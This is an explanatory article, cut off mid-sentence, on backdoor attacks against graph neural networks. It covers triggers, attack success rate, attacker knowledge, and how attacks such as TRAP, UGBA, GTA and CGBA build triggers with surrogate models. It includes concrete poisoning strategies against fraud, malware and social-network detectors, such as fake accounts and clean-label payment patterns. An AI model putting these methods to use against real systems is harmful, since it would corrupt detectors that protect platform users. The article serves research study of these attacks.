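# Black-box graph backdoor attacks: trigger transfer and defence of unseen models

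## What is a graph backdoor attack and how is its success measured?

A graph backdoor attack plants a hidden pattern, called the trigger, in a model's training data. The trained model then gives an answer the attacker chose, called the target class, whenever an input contains the trigger. The model works normally on other inputs, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything.

The models at risk are graph neural networks (GNNs), which are neural networks that take a graph as input. They are used in fraud detection, malware detection and healthcare, and attackers often have an obvious motive. For example, the owner of a fake account would like the detector to classify it as genuine. Researchers had studied backdoors in image classifiers for years before *Graph Backdoor* (2020) and *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021), which each claim to present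 the first such attack on GNNs. As late as 2025, Yang, Li and colleagues wrote in *Exploring Graph Neural Backdoors in Vehicular Networks* that only academic research had revealed the threat.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. In most datasets, each node also has features, a list of numbers that describe it. In Cora, a small citation network often used as a benchmark, each node is a document, each edge is a citation, and 1,433 features record which words the document contains.

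*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) formally defines the two GNN tasks relevant here. In node classification, the network predicts a label for each node, such as the subject of a document. In graph classification, the dataset contains many graphs, and the network predicts a single label for each whole graph.

Both jobs rest on message passing. A GNN works in layers, and in each layer every node gathers the current representations of its neighbours (at the start these are simply their features), merges them, and combines the result with its own. In the simplified GCN layer that Xu and colleagues give, merging and combining amount to one average:

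new h(v) = ReLU( W · mean of h(u) over v and all its neighbours )

W is a matrix that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last layer, a classifier turns each node's representation into a label. For graph classification, a readout step first combines all the node representations into one, for instance by adding them.

Because the layer averages over neighbours, an attacker can change a node's representation by attaching a new node to it. Suppose every node has a single feature and the layer only takes the mean, without W or ReLU. Node v has the value 0.2 and its two neighbours have 0.1 and 0.3, so the layer gives v a value of 0.2. If an attacker attaches one trigger node with the value 1.0, the mean becomes (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.4. This doubles v's representation without changing its own feature or those of its original neighbours. The effect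 is smaller on a well-connected node. If v had 20 neighbours and the same starting mean, the same trigger node would move it only to about 0.24. A second layer spreads the change to v's neighbours and also lets trigger nodes two steps away affect v.

Architectures differ in how they do the merging, and four of them recur in work on backdoors.

- The graph convolutional network (GCN) comes from Kipf and Welling's *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016) and takes a kind of average. The exact formula also scales each neighbour by the number of edges at both ends, so a trigger node with a single edge would get a weight of about 0.35 in the example above, where the plain mean gives it 0.25.
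- In the graph attention network (GAT), which Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, proposed, each neighbour has a learned weight, and a trigger node may count for much more than a quarter or much less.
- The graph isomorphism network (GIN), by Xu and colleagues, adds where GCN averages, then applies a small neural network. In the example the sum goes from 0.6 to 1.6.
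- GraphSAGE, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec's *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017), draws a fixed-size random sample of neighbours, merges those, and sets the result beside the node's own representation without blending the two. On a node with many neighbours, the sample can miss the trigger.

### The stages of an attack

A social network might sort its users into classes and take some of its training labels from reports by users. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses roughly this case to argue that backdoors are practical. The attacker first chooses some accounts that will end up in the training data, called the poisoned nodes. The attacker then attaches a trigger to each one, such as three fake accounts linked to one another and to the chosen account. Finally, the attacker gets every poisoned node labelled with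 the target class, which is not hard where labels come from the public.

The attacker has no further part in training. The platform trains its own GNN on the data, and the attacker doesn't need to know its architecture. Once the model is deployed, the attacker attaches a new trigger to an account that was not in the training data, and the model assigns that account to the target class.

The reason this works lies in what training minimises. On poisoned data the total error has two parts:

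sum over clean labelled nodes of loss( f(v), true label ) + sum over poisoned nodes of loss( f(v with trigger), target class )

Here f is the model and the loss measures how far a prediction is from the recorded label. The poisoned nodes may have little in common apart from the trigger, so the easiest way to reduce the second sum is to associate the trigger with the target class. Training on the clean nodes, which are usually far more numerous, pushes the model to predict correctly when the trigger is absent. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, write the result as a pair of conditions: GNN(x + Δ) = y_t and GNN(x) = y, where Δ is the trigger, y_t the target class and y the true label. Both conditions are needed because a model that always predicted y_t would satisfy the first but be too inaccurate to deploy.

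Two other kinds of attack use only half of this procedure. An evasion attack changes only the inputs to a trained model. Ordinary poisoning changes only the training data, to make the model less accurate. Nettack, a well-known example, alters edges so that GNNs misclassify chosen nodes. A backdoor needs the trigger at both stages. To check how much each stage contributes, Zhang and colleagues ran their attack on three graph classification datasets with the trigger in the training graphs only, in the test graphs only, in both, and in neither. They counted how often the model assigned the target class to test graphs from other classes.

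| Where the trigger appears | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Training graphs only | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Test graphs only | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Both | 78% | 82% | 75% |

The backdoor is clear on Twitter, where neither half of the attack alone exceeds 28%. It is less clear on COLLAB, where a model trained on clean data already assigns the target class to 52% of the triggered graphs, so much of the 75% is ordinary misclassification. Zhang and colleagues explain that the target class has the most training graphs in COLLAB, which biases the model's mistakes towards it.

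### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

The pair of conditions gives the field its two standard measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class, divided by the number of all triggered test inputs. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. A successful backdoor has a high ASR and a clean accuracy close to that of an unattacked model, because an owner who keeps a clean validation set would notice a large drop. On Twitter, with GIN as the architecture, the attack by Zhang and colleagues reached an ASR of 82% while accuracy on clean graphs slipped from 71% to 69%. (They call the 69% "backdoor accuracy" and keep "clean accuracy" for the unattacked model. Most later papers use "clean accuracy" for both.)

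Studies calculate ASR differently, and this can change the result substantially. Zhang and colleagues put the trigger only into test graphs whose true label is not the target class. Dai and colleagues don't mention such a filter in their protocol. Without one, if a fifth of the triggered nodes already belong to the target class and the model classifies them correctly, the ASR is at least 20% even if the trigger has no effect.

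Node classification is more complicated because training and test nodes can sit in the same graph. In the transductive setup that Kipf and Welling used, the network trains on the entire graph, including the features and edges of the test nodes but not their labels. In an inductive setup, the training graph excludes the test nodes. Hamilton and colleagues argued for the inductive setting because new users and posts constantly appear in real systems. This setting is also harder and more realistic for an attacker, who cannot tailor the trigger to particular victims in advance.

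Dai and colleagues create their inductive split by removing a random 20% of the nodes. They later attach triggers to half of the removed nodes to measure the attack success rate (ASR) and use the other half, left clean, to measure clean accuracy. The remaining 80% of nodes form the training graph, and only a small share of them are labelled. In Cora, each measure uses about 270 nodes, so a single node changes the ASR by more than a third of a percentage point.

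These datasets appear often. The first five are single graphs for node classification, and the others are collections of small graphs for graph classification.

| Dataset | What it holds | Size | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Documents and citations | 2,708 nodes | 7 |
| Citeseer | Documents and citations | 3,327 nodes | 6 |
| Pubmed | Documents and citations | 19,717 nodes | 3 |
| Flickr | Image captions, linked if they share properties | 89,250 nodes | 7 |
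| OGB-arxiv | A large citation network | 169,343 nodes | 40 |
| Bitcoin | A transaction and those it exchanges bitcoin with; licit or illicit | 658 graphs | 2 |
| Twitter | A user with followers and followees; genuine or fake | 1,481 graphs | 2 |
| COLLAB | A researcher and collaborators; field of physics | 5,000 graphs | 3 |

### What an attack budget buys

An ASR means little without the attack budget, which is the number of training nodes or graphs the attacker may alter and the permitted size of each trigger. The clearest example is the simplest attack, by Zhang and colleagues, which uses a small random graph as its trigger. Later papers call it SBA, for subgraph-based backdoor attack.

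To build the trigger, the attacker chooses a number of nodes t and an edge density ρ, then connects each of the t(t−1)/2 pairs of nodes independently with probability ρ. To insert the trigger into a training graph, the attacker picks t of the graph's nodes at random and replaces the connections among them with the trigger's, without adding any nodes. By default, the trigger has 20% as many nodes as the average graph in the dataset, ρ is 0.8, and the attacker poisons 5% of the training graphs. For Twitter, the trigger has 13 nodes and about 62 edges, and the attacker inserts it into roughly 49 of the 987 training graphs.

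The trigger's exact pattern hardly matters. When Zhang and colleagues drew a new random trigger of the same size and density for every graph, the ASR on Twitter was 81%, against 82% for a single fixed trigger. They suspect that the random triggers are similar enough for the model to learn them as a group. Random triggers also worked better than triggers generated to resemble natural networks, presumably because these are harder to tell from clean data.

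For node classification, Dai and colleagues adapted the attack so that it attaches new nodes to the poisoned one. Their SBA-Samp connects the trigger's nodes at random and samples their features from real nodes in the training graph. SBA-Gen is the same except that it draws the features from a normal distribution fitted to the real ones. They ran both on OGB-arxiv with three-node triggers and GraphSAGE as the target model, the model the attacker wants to compromise. They also ran GTA, the attack from *Graph Backdoor*, which learns a separate trigger for each input.

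| Poisoned nodes | Share of all nodes | SBA-Samp ASR | SBA-Gen ASR | GTA ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.08% | 37.4% |
| 240 | 0.14% | 1.7% | 18.1% | 62.4% |
| 400 | 0.24% | 10.8% | 32.1% | 72.4% |
| 800 | 0.47% | 34.5% | 54.3% | 82.7% |
| 2,400 | 1.42% | 75.5% | 85.9% | 94.8% |

SBA-Samp has essentially no effect with 80 poisoned nodes, but succeeds 75.5% of the time with 2,400. The second figure calls for some caution. In a separate comparison of defences, with 2,400 poisoned nodes and supposedly the same settings, Dai and colleagues report 61.0% for undefended SBA-Samp and 70.8% for SBA-Gen, while GTA stays at 94.8%. They do not explain the gap. With either figure, SBA-Samp's success rises steeply with the number of poisoned nodes, but a ten-point difference between two random-trigger attacks probably means little.

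The 2,400 falsely labelled nodes are a tiny share of the graph but could be a much larger share of the training labels. In the main experiments of Dai and colleagues, only about 10% of the nodes carry labels. If the same split applied here, the falsely labelled nodes would make up more than a tenth of all the labels the model learned from, which is a lot of bad data for an owner to overlook.

Raw counts of poisoned nodes also aren't comparable across datasets. In the main experiments, poisoning ten nodes in Cora gave SBA-Samp an ASR of 34.9%, almost the same as poisoning 800 nodes in OGB-arxiv. The fractions are similar, since ten nodes are 0.37% of Cora and 800 are 0.47% of OGB-arxiv. The match in ASR may be partly luck, because the Cora figure is an average over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, and some of it could come from nodes that already belonged to the target class.

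## What does the attacker know and control in the black-box setting?

The attack budget limits how much training data an attacker may alter, but it doesn't specify what the attacker can see or do later. In the strict black-box setting, the attacker doesn't know the target model's architecture or parameters and can't query the model by feeding it inputs and observing the outputs. The attacker can still poison some of the training data, so even an attacker with "no access to the target model" has a lot of power.

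"Access" covers several permissions that don't always come together. An attacker may be able to read the training data, alter it, or both. A bank's customers, for example, add to its transaction graph with every payment but can't see the graph. Setting labels is a separate permission, since someone who adds a fake account to a social network doesn't necessarily decide how the platform classifies it. An attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters, for instance if a company announces that it uses a GAT but keeps the trained model private. The attacker might also know of any defence in place and the training paradigm, such as whether the GNN learns from labels alone or starts from an encoder pre-trained without them. Once the model is in use, the attacker needs to attach triggers to its inputs.

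The combinations vary across six attacks. *Graph Backdoor* presents GTA, and Dai and colleagues propose UGBA as an improvement on it, with triggers that resemble the nodes they attach to. *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (Yang, De Vel and colleagues, 2022) presents TRAP, whose trigger is a handful of added or deleted edges. In *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) use tools that explain a GNN's predictions to decide where to put the trigger. In *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks*, Sun, Dai and Wu (2024) use a single node as the trigger to attack models that predict whether two nodes are connected. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (Liu and Li, 2025) presents CP-GBA, which is meant to work under any training paradigm.

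| The attacker can... | GTA (graph classification) | TRAP | UGBA | Explainability-based | Single-node | CP-GBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read training data | A sample, about 1% | Yes | Yes | A sample | Yes | A small part, as stated |
| Alter training data | No, alters the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Set labels | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Know the architecture | Encoder only | No | No | Yes | No | No |
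| Know the parameters | Encoder only, and changes them | No | No | Yes, and changes them | No | No |
| Know the training paradigm | Not the fine-tuning | Supervised | Supervised | Supervised | Link prediction | No |
| Know the defence | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Query the target model | Not needed | No | No | Not needed | No | No |
| Attach triggers at test time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

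Some of these entries assume more access than they appear to. Liu and Li give their attacker only a small part of the training data, yet their method first trains a GCN on the training graph and later optimises the triggers over that graph's unlabelled nodes. An attacker who had scraped only a small part of a network would have to do both steps on that part, and the triggers might be worse.

The single-node attack seems to need the least knowledge, because Sun and colleagues use neither a surrogate model nor gradients. They give the trigger node the features that are rarest in the training graph, connect it to both ends of some unlinked pairs, and mark those pairs as linked. On Cora, about five poisoned pairs were enough for an ASR of 95% against a standard link predictor. Some of that success may be unrelated to the backdoor, since sharing a neighbour makes two nodes' GNN embeddings more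 similar anyway. But edges are the labels in link prediction, so marking a pair as linked means adding an edge between two nodes that the attacker may not own. On a social network, for example, an attacker can use a fake account to send friend requests to two strangers, but can't make them befriend each other.

### Black-box or gray-box?

The names researchers give these settings don't reliably match the attacker knowledge listed in the table. Yang and colleagues call TRAP a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't know the target model's architecture or parameters. Liu and Li call CP-GBA gray-box, although their attacker, as defined, knows less and has only part of the data and no knowledge of the training paradigm. This is probably because Yang and colleagues count only knowledge of the model, while Liu and Li also count knowledge of the data.

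Xu and colleagues use "gray-box" to mean that the attacker changes the parameters of a pre-trained model but not its architecture. CP-GBA uses the same term for an attacker with far less access. Xu and colleagues defend their setting as realistic by pointing out that malicious users could supply training data, but supplying data doesn't let anyone edit a model's parameters directly.

"Black-box" has another meaning in work on adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion attacks. Yang and colleagues describe the black-box attackers in that literature as having feedback from queries. A reader used to this meaning would wrongly assume that TRAP's attacker can make queries, and might not expect the attacker to edit the training set.

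### GTA trains the trigger and the model together

GTA uses model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a model and then passes it on. Most of the other attacks in the table use data poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training data and someone else trains the model.

In *Graph Backdoor*, the attacker supplies a pre-trained GNN that a user downloads as an encoder, the part that turns a graph into a representation. The user then adds a classifier and fine-tunes the system, training it further on their own data.

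To do this, the attacker starts from a clean encoder, f₀, and trains a backdoored version, f, alongside a trigger generator. The generator is a small neural network that takes a few nodes from an input graph and outputs new edges and features for them. The attacker swaps this new subgraph in for the original one, so every graph gets its own trigger. Training alternates between two losses:

attack loss = average distance between f(G with trigger) and f(G′), for G outside the target class and G′ inside it

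retention loss = average distance between f(G) and f₀(G), for clean graphs G

A low attack loss means that triggered graphs have nearly the same representations as members of the target class, so almost any classifier placed on top will confuse the two. A low retention loss means that the encoder represents ordinary graphs much as the clean encoder did. Neither loss involves the user's classifier, so the attacker doesn't need to know it.

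The attacker doesn't need much data either. One experiment started with a publicly available GCN pre-trained on 456,000 molecules, and the user's task was to classify about 10,000 others by toxicity. GTA reached an ASR of 92.5% with 0.2% of the user's dataset, or roughly 20 molecules, and 99.2% with 5%.

Yang and colleagues describe GTA as a white-box attack that needs full control of the target model, whereas *Graph Backdoor* presents it as agnostic about the downstream model. Each description is about half right for graph classification, where the attacker controls the encoder completely but knows nothing about the classifier or the fine-tuning. In the node classification version, the attacker also has the whole graph and the classifier, so the claim to be agnostic doesn't apply there.

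Later researchers often convert GTA into a data-poisoning attack by training the generator against a surrogate model, which can greatly change the results. On WinMal, a set of 1,361 graphs that record the function calls in Windows programs, the original attack had an ASR of 100% with a GraphSAGE encoder. When Yang and colleagues used a GCN as the surrogate model and poisoned 5% of the data, GTA's ASR was 11.8% against a GCN and 16.1% against GraphSAGE. The experiments differ in other ways, so losing control of the model may not explain the whole drop. The converted attack can also work well, reaching 94.3% against a GCN on the molecule dataset FRANKENSTEIN. Dai and colleagues also used a GCN as the surrogate model for GTA in their main experiments, so their figures measure the converted attack and don't show how dangerous a tampered encoder would be.

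### Three places to attack

An attacker with no control over the model needs to be able to tamper with the training data and to modify inputs after training, and usually needs some control of the labels too. Whether a real attacker could do all of this depends heavily on where the graph comes from.

A scraped social network is probably the attacker's best opportunity. In the case Liu and Li describe, the attacker creates fake users on a public network, and other people later crawl the network and train models on it. The attacker can crawl it too, though perhaps at a different time and without any labels that the trainer adds afterwards. Adding nodes takes little effort. On OGB-arxiv, Dai and colleagues poisoned 160 nodes with triggers of at most three nodes each, which would take at most 480 fake accounts on a social network. Those accounts would need profiles that produce roughly the right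 features, and some users might have to accept a connection request.

The attacker's control over labels is less certain. False reports help only where the platform takes its labels from users, and false labels will be much harder to get if trained moderators check every account. Attaching the trigger at test time is easier, because an attacker who owns the account they want classified as the target class doesn't need anyone else's cooperation.

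An attacker can read a published molecule dataset more easily, because everyone downloads the same files. The publisher, or someone who runs a popular copy, can change any graph or label, while an ordinary user can generally change neither. TRAP's attacker is in the publisher's position, since Yang and colleagues have the attacker release the poisoned dataset for others to train on.

The attacker may struggle at test time to get a molecule with the trigger into the classifier. TRAP changes five edges per graph by default, and the molecules in FRANKENSTEIN have about 18 edges on average, so the trigger changes more than a quarter of a typical molecule's bonds. TRAP picks the edges by their estimated effect on the surrogate model, without checking that the result is chemically possible. A simple validity check might therefore catch many of these triggers, both in the training set and at test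 time. The attacker could try to synthesise a real compound that contains the trigger, but changing a molecule's structure can change its toxicity, so the label the attacker intended to be wrong might be correct.

*Graph Backdoor* considers a similar problem with Android apps, where the real input is a program and the attacker may change its call graph only in ways that respect the program's constraints. GTA performed about as well with these constraints as without them. This is some evidence that such constraints need not weaken an attack, but the attacker in this experiment also controlled the encoder, which a black-box attacker wouldn't.

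A company's private transaction graph presents almost the reverse difficulties. Customers add to the graph whenever they pay someone, and they can keep doing so after the model is deployed. An attacker also has an obvious motive. Xu and colleagues give the example of an illegal Bitcoin transaction that the model classifies as legal. Bitcoin's ledger is public, but a bank's records aren't, so an outsider can't read the bank's training graph.

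This is a serious obstacle for the attacks in the table. TRAP, UGBA and CP-GBA train a surrogate model on the target's training data, and even the single-node attack needs a count of how often each feature occurs there, so none of them would work as described. Xu and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that an attacker can often synthesise data instead, but synthetic payments may not look much like a particular bank's. Random triggers like those of SBA require less knowledge but a larger attack budget. An employee with access to the records could avoid the problem, so for this kind of graph an insider seems a more plausible black-box attacker than a customer.

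Labels are a problem here too. The company's investigators decide which transactions were fraudulent, and a customer can't overrule them.

### Attacks that leave the labels alone

In a clean-label attack, the attacker poisons only training items that already belong to the target class, so no labels need to be falsified. In the bank's case, a customer could make honest payments arranged in the trigger's pattern. The bank would correctly label them legitimate, and the customer would later arrange the same pattern around a fraudulent payment.

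Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, argue that the realistic setting is one where the attacker leaves labels unchanged, because altering them is impractical. In their preliminary analysis, existing graph backdoor attacks generally failed under this restriction. A false label leads the model to rely on the trigger, but when the label is true, the node's ordinary features already predict it, so learning the trigger improves the model's predictions little.

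The attacker therefore has to make the trigger more useful to the model. In *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this with an attack called CGBA. They train a GCN as a surrogate model and look for target-class nodes that it classifies with low confidence, since a trigger can help most when a node's ordinary features don't clearly indicate its class. They prefer nodes with few neighbours, to limit the damage to clean accuracy. They then overwrite the 5% of features that matter most to the surrogate's predictions with values optimised to push the nodes firmly into the target class.

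Xia and colleagues compared this with a clean-label attack that puts random feature values on random nodes of the target class. These are their results with 2% of the training nodes poisoned in Cora and 1% in Pubmed:

| Dataset and target model | Random clean-label trigger, ASR | CGBA, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 61.7% | 98.9% |
| Cora, GraphSAGE | 83.2% | 100% |
| Pubmed, GCN | 47.2% | 96.7% |
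| Pubmed, GraphSAGE | 62.8% | 100% |

The random trigger may be even weaker than it looks, because Xia and colleagues don't mention excluding test nodes that already belong to the target class. Pubmed has three classes, so those nodes alone could produce an ASR of about a third. CGBA's figures are too high for this to matter much.

In the same work, CGBA also beat UGBA, which does change labels, by 98.9% to 92.6% on Cora without a defence. CGBA's attacker can rewrite the features of existing nodes, while UGBA's can only attach new ones, so the comparison doesn't show that label control is worthless. In Cora, 5% of the features is about 72 words in a document. An attacker who owns the poisoned nodes, as the bank's customer would, can change that many, but could not do so in nodes that belong to other people.

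*A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) describes an attack on graph classification. Its trigger consists of nodes that occur naturally in the training set, and the attacker leaves the structure of the graphs unchanged.

An attacker who does not change labels can poison only nodes that already belong to the target class, which could be a tight limit if that class is rare. The attacker also needs a carefully optimised trigger, because a random one works poorly. In CGBA's case, optimising the trigger requires a surrogate model and the training data to build that model. The bank's customer therefore no longer has to influence the investigators' labels, but has even more need of records that only the bank can see.

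## How is a trigger built without access to the target model?

An attacker who can't see the target model usually trains a surrogate model on the same data. Because the attacker can read the surrogate's parameters, they can calculate which changes to a graph would push the surrogate's prediction towards the target class. They then put those changes into the training data and hope the changes affect the target model the same way.

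### Two nested problems

Dai and colleagues state the attacker's problem formally for node classification. Slightly simplified, it has two levels:

Outer problem: choose g to minimise the sum over v in U of loss( f_θ*(v with g(v)), y_t )

Inner problem: θ* is the θ that minimises the sum over v in L of loss( f_θ(v), y_v ) + the sum over v in P of loss( f_θ(v with g(v)), y_t )

- f_θ is the surrogate model with parameters θ, and θ* stands for its parameters after training.
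- g is the rule that gives each node its trigger, so g(v) is the trigger for node v.
- L is the set of clean labelled nodes, and y_v is the label of node v.
- P is the set of poisoned nodes, which all carry the target class y_t as their label.
- U is the set of unlabelled nodes in the training graph.
- The loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the stated label a high probability.

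The inner problem is ordinary training on poisoned data. The outer problem adjusts the triggers so that the trained surrogate assigns the target class to as many nodes in U as possible. The nodes in U stand in for the ones the attacker will target later but can't see yet. The full version also lets the attacker choose P and limits the number of poisoned nodes and the size of each trigger.

The two problems are hard to solve together because g appears in both. If the attacker changes a trigger, the poisoned data change, and so do the parameters of a surrogate trained on them. The attacker would have to train a new surrogate from scratch to evaluate each candidate exactly, so practical attacks take shortcuts.

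In the original formula, f is the target model. The attacker doesn't know its architecture, so they have to solve the problem for a surrogate model instead, and even a trigger that is ideal for the surrogate isn't guaranteed to work on any other model. The surrogate-based attacks described below all use a two-layer GCN as the surrogate. Yang and colleagues chose it for TRAP because they consider its message passing typical of GNNs.

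### TRAP: choosing which edges to flip

TRAP attacks graph classification by adding and deleting edges. To simplify the problem, it trains the surrogate once, on the original data, and then keeps it fixed. Yang and colleagues write their attack as a two-level problem, but the inner problem contains no triggers, so the surrogate never learns from a poisoned graph. They also derive a longer gradient that would account for a trigger's effect on the surrogate's parameters, but their published algorithm refers to the simpler one.

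After training the surrogate, the attacker randomly picks some graphs from outside the target class y_t and relabels them as y_t. For each graph, the attacker computes the attack loss, which is the surrogate's loss when y_t is treated as the correct label. This loss is usually high at first, because the surrogate still predicts the graph's true class. The attacker must then lower it with at most M edge changes.

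To find the best changes, TRAP uses the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge and a 0 for every other pair. A GCN uses these entries as weights when it combines the features of neighbouring nodes, so TRAP can calculate a gradient for every pair, including those without an edge. A pair's gradient measures how the loss would change if its entry rose slightly.

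A positive gradient means that a stronger edge would raise the loss, so the attacker would like to delete it. A negative gradient means that a stronger edge would lower the loss, so the attacker would like to add it. But the attacker can delete only edges that exist and add only edges that don't. TRAP handles this with a score for each pair of nodes u and v:

S(u,v) = gradient × (2a − 1)

Here a is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't, so the bracket equals 1 for an existing edge and −1 for a missing one. The score is then an estimate of how far the loss would fall if the attacker flipped the pair. TRAP flips the M pairs with the highest scores. Suppose M is 2 and there are four candidates:

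| Pair | Edge exists? | Gradient | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | +0.4 | 0.4 | Delete |
| 2 | No | −0.7 | 0.7 | Add |
| 3 | Yes | −0.9 | −0.9 | None |
| 4 | No | +0.2 | −0.2 | None |

The attacker deletes the first edge and adds the second, which lowers the loss by an estimated 1.1. The third pair has the largest gradient, but the attacker leaves it unchanged because deleting that edge would raise the loss.

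The estimate can be quite inaccurate because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a flip changes an entry from 0 to 1 or back. TRAP also calculates all the scores on the unaltered graph and then makes the M flips together. If two missing edges would connect the same node to the same cluster, both could score highly even though the second adds little once the first is there. The attacker could recalculate the scores after each flip, but this would take roughly M times as long.

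A single flip is rarely enough. On Fingerprint, a dataset of fingerprints in graph form, TRAP's ASR against a GCN was about 30% with one flip and 70% with five, and only slightly higher with seven. Five flips are a large change for these graphs, which have fewer than eight edges on average.

At test time, the attacker runs the same calculation on each new graph, so they have to keep the surrogate. The resulting triggers have no fixed pattern, which makes it less obvious what the target model learns from them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the flips move a graph's representation towards those of the target class, and that a similar movement occurs in other GNNs because they also pass messages along edges. They compare the triggered graphs to adversarial examples, which often cause errors in models other than the one they were designed for.

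If that explanation is right, some of TRAP's success may not depend on the backdoor, since the same flips could fool a model trained on clean data. Yang and colleagues don't report how often their triggers fool an unpoisoned model, so it's unclear how much the poisoning contributes.

For an attacker who doesn't know the target model, TRAP's main advantage is that it's simple and takes little compute. It needs one training run, and then one gradient calculation per graph. Its disadvantage is that it selects every flip for its effect on one clean GCN and doesn't look for triggers that a model would learn easily from poisoned data.

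### UGBA: a network that produces triggers

UGBA targets node classification and comes closer to solving the two-level problem as stated. It first chooses which nodes to poison, then trains a small neural network to produce a trigger for any node.

Dai and colleagues argue that random selection wastes part of the budget, because the attacker may poison several nodes that are nearly alike. UGBA looks for a varied and representative set instead. It trains a GCN on the labelled nodes and uses it to compute a representation of every node, which reflects both the node's features and its surroundings. Then, for each class except the target class, it sorts the unlabelled nodes that the GCN places in that class into K clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm that also finds the centre of each cluster. Each node v gets a score:

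m(v) = distance from v's representation to the centre of its cluster + λ × number of v's neighbours

Nodes near a centre are the most representative. The second term, weighted by λ, is there because a false label on a well-connected node can affect many neighbours and reduce clean accuracy, which might alert the owner.

Suppose λ is 0.01. A node at distance 0.2 from its centre with 50 neighbours scores 0.7, and a node at distance 0.5 with two neighbours scores 0.52. By this reasoning, the attacker should prefer the second node and, in general, low scores. Dai and colleagues write that they select the highest scores, which would favour outlying nodes with many neighbours. This is presumably an error in the description, but anyone who reimplements the attack from the text would have to decide whether to select high or low scores.

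The attacker divides the budget evenly among the clusters. On OGB-arxiv, for example, 160 poisoned nodes spread over 39 classes come to about four per class.

The evidence that selection helps is fairly good, though the benefit seems to depend on the dataset. When Dai and colleagues replaced it with random selection, UGBA's ASR fell and varied more from run to run. Their comparison with GTA, which poisons random nodes, gives a rough idea of where it matters. These are the results against an undefended GCN, the same architecture as the surrogate:

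| Dataset | GTA | UGBA |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Pubmed | 92.8% | 96.3% |
| Flickr | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| OGB-arxiv | 75.2% | 98.8% |

Only OGB-arxiv shows a large gain. It has the most nodes and by far the most classes, so a random sample is more likely to leave out whole regions of the graph. Unlike the other attack, UGBA also has to make its triggers resemble the nodes they attach to, which may make it less successful on Flickr.

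The second part of UGBA is the trigger generator, a two-layer neural network that takes the features of one node and outputs a trigger for it. Its input includes no information about the node's neighbourhood. For a three-node trigger on OGB-arxiv, where each node has 128 features, the output is 384 feature values and a 3 × 3 table of edges.

An edge is either present or absent, but training needs values that can change gradually. UGBA therefore rounds the edge values to 0 or 1 when it builds the trigger and uses the unrounded values to compute gradients. Dai and colleagues don't describe similar rounding for features. In Cora, each feature records only whether a word is present, so a trigger with fractional values might not correspond to any real document.

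UGBA trains the generator and the surrogate in alternation:

1. Attach the current triggers to the poisoned nodes and train the surrogate for five steps, with the generator fixed.
2. Adjust the generator for one step so that the surrogate assigns the target class to more of the nodes that carry triggers, with the surrogate fixed.
3. Repeat until the results stop improving, then attach the final triggers to the poisoned nodes and release the graph.

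Five training steps are far too few to train a surrogate fully, but each round continues from the surrogate's previous parameters, so the surrogate can adapt as the triggers change. In the second step, UGBA treats the surrogate's parameters as constants. This ignores that different triggers would have produced a different surrogate, but the next five training steps partly correct the error.

Unlike TRAP's surrogate, UGBA's has already begun to associate the triggers with the target class, so the generator can produce a pattern that wouldn't fool a clean model but that a model learns easily from a few false labels. But the pattern may be one that a GCN in particular learns easily. GraphSAGE, for instance, might leave the trigger out when it samples a node's neighbours, and UGBA's training doesn't account for that.

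Small triggers are enough, at least when the architectures match. On OGB-arxiv, one trigger node gave an ASR of 83.0% and two gave 98.9%, and adding a third, fourth or fifth did not improve it. These figures are probably for a GCN target, because the 98.8% for three nodes matches the GCN result in the table above rather than UGBA's 96.6% average over three architectures.

UGBA takes little computing power. Dai and colleagues trained it on OGB-arxiv in 42 seconds on one graphics card, and it produces a trigger for a new node in about two milliseconds. An attacker could therefore easily train against several architectures at once to depend less on a single surrogate, but UGBA uses only the GCN.

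### Attacks without a surrogate

A surrogate model may mislead the attacker, so some attacks do not use one. SBA uses random triggers instead, but they need a large attack budget. The single-node attack on link prediction by Sun and colleagues replaces optimisation with counting and needs only a small budget.

The attack assumes that every feature is either 0 or 1. The trigger node gets a 1 for the k features that occur least often in the training graph and a 0 for the rest. On Cora, setting k to 1% of all features selects about 14 words that hardly any document contains.

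The attacker then poisons the unlinked pairs whose two nodes have the lowest combined number of non-zero features. Sun and colleagues reason that nodes with few features interfere less with what the model learns about the trigger. On Cora and CiteSeer, random pairs worked almost as well, probably because most nodes there have few features. On two larger datasets, CS and Physics, the choice of pairs made a clear difference.

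The way link predictors work helps to explain why so crude a method succeeds. The simplest of the models that Sun and colleagues attacked, the graph auto-encoder, uses a GCN to turn each node into a vector called an embedding. It then multiplies the embeddings of two nodes together (their inner product) and converts the result into a probability that they are linked. Suppose the trigger node adds the same vector t to the embeddings of nodes A and B, ignoring the scaling that a GCN would apply. The product becomes

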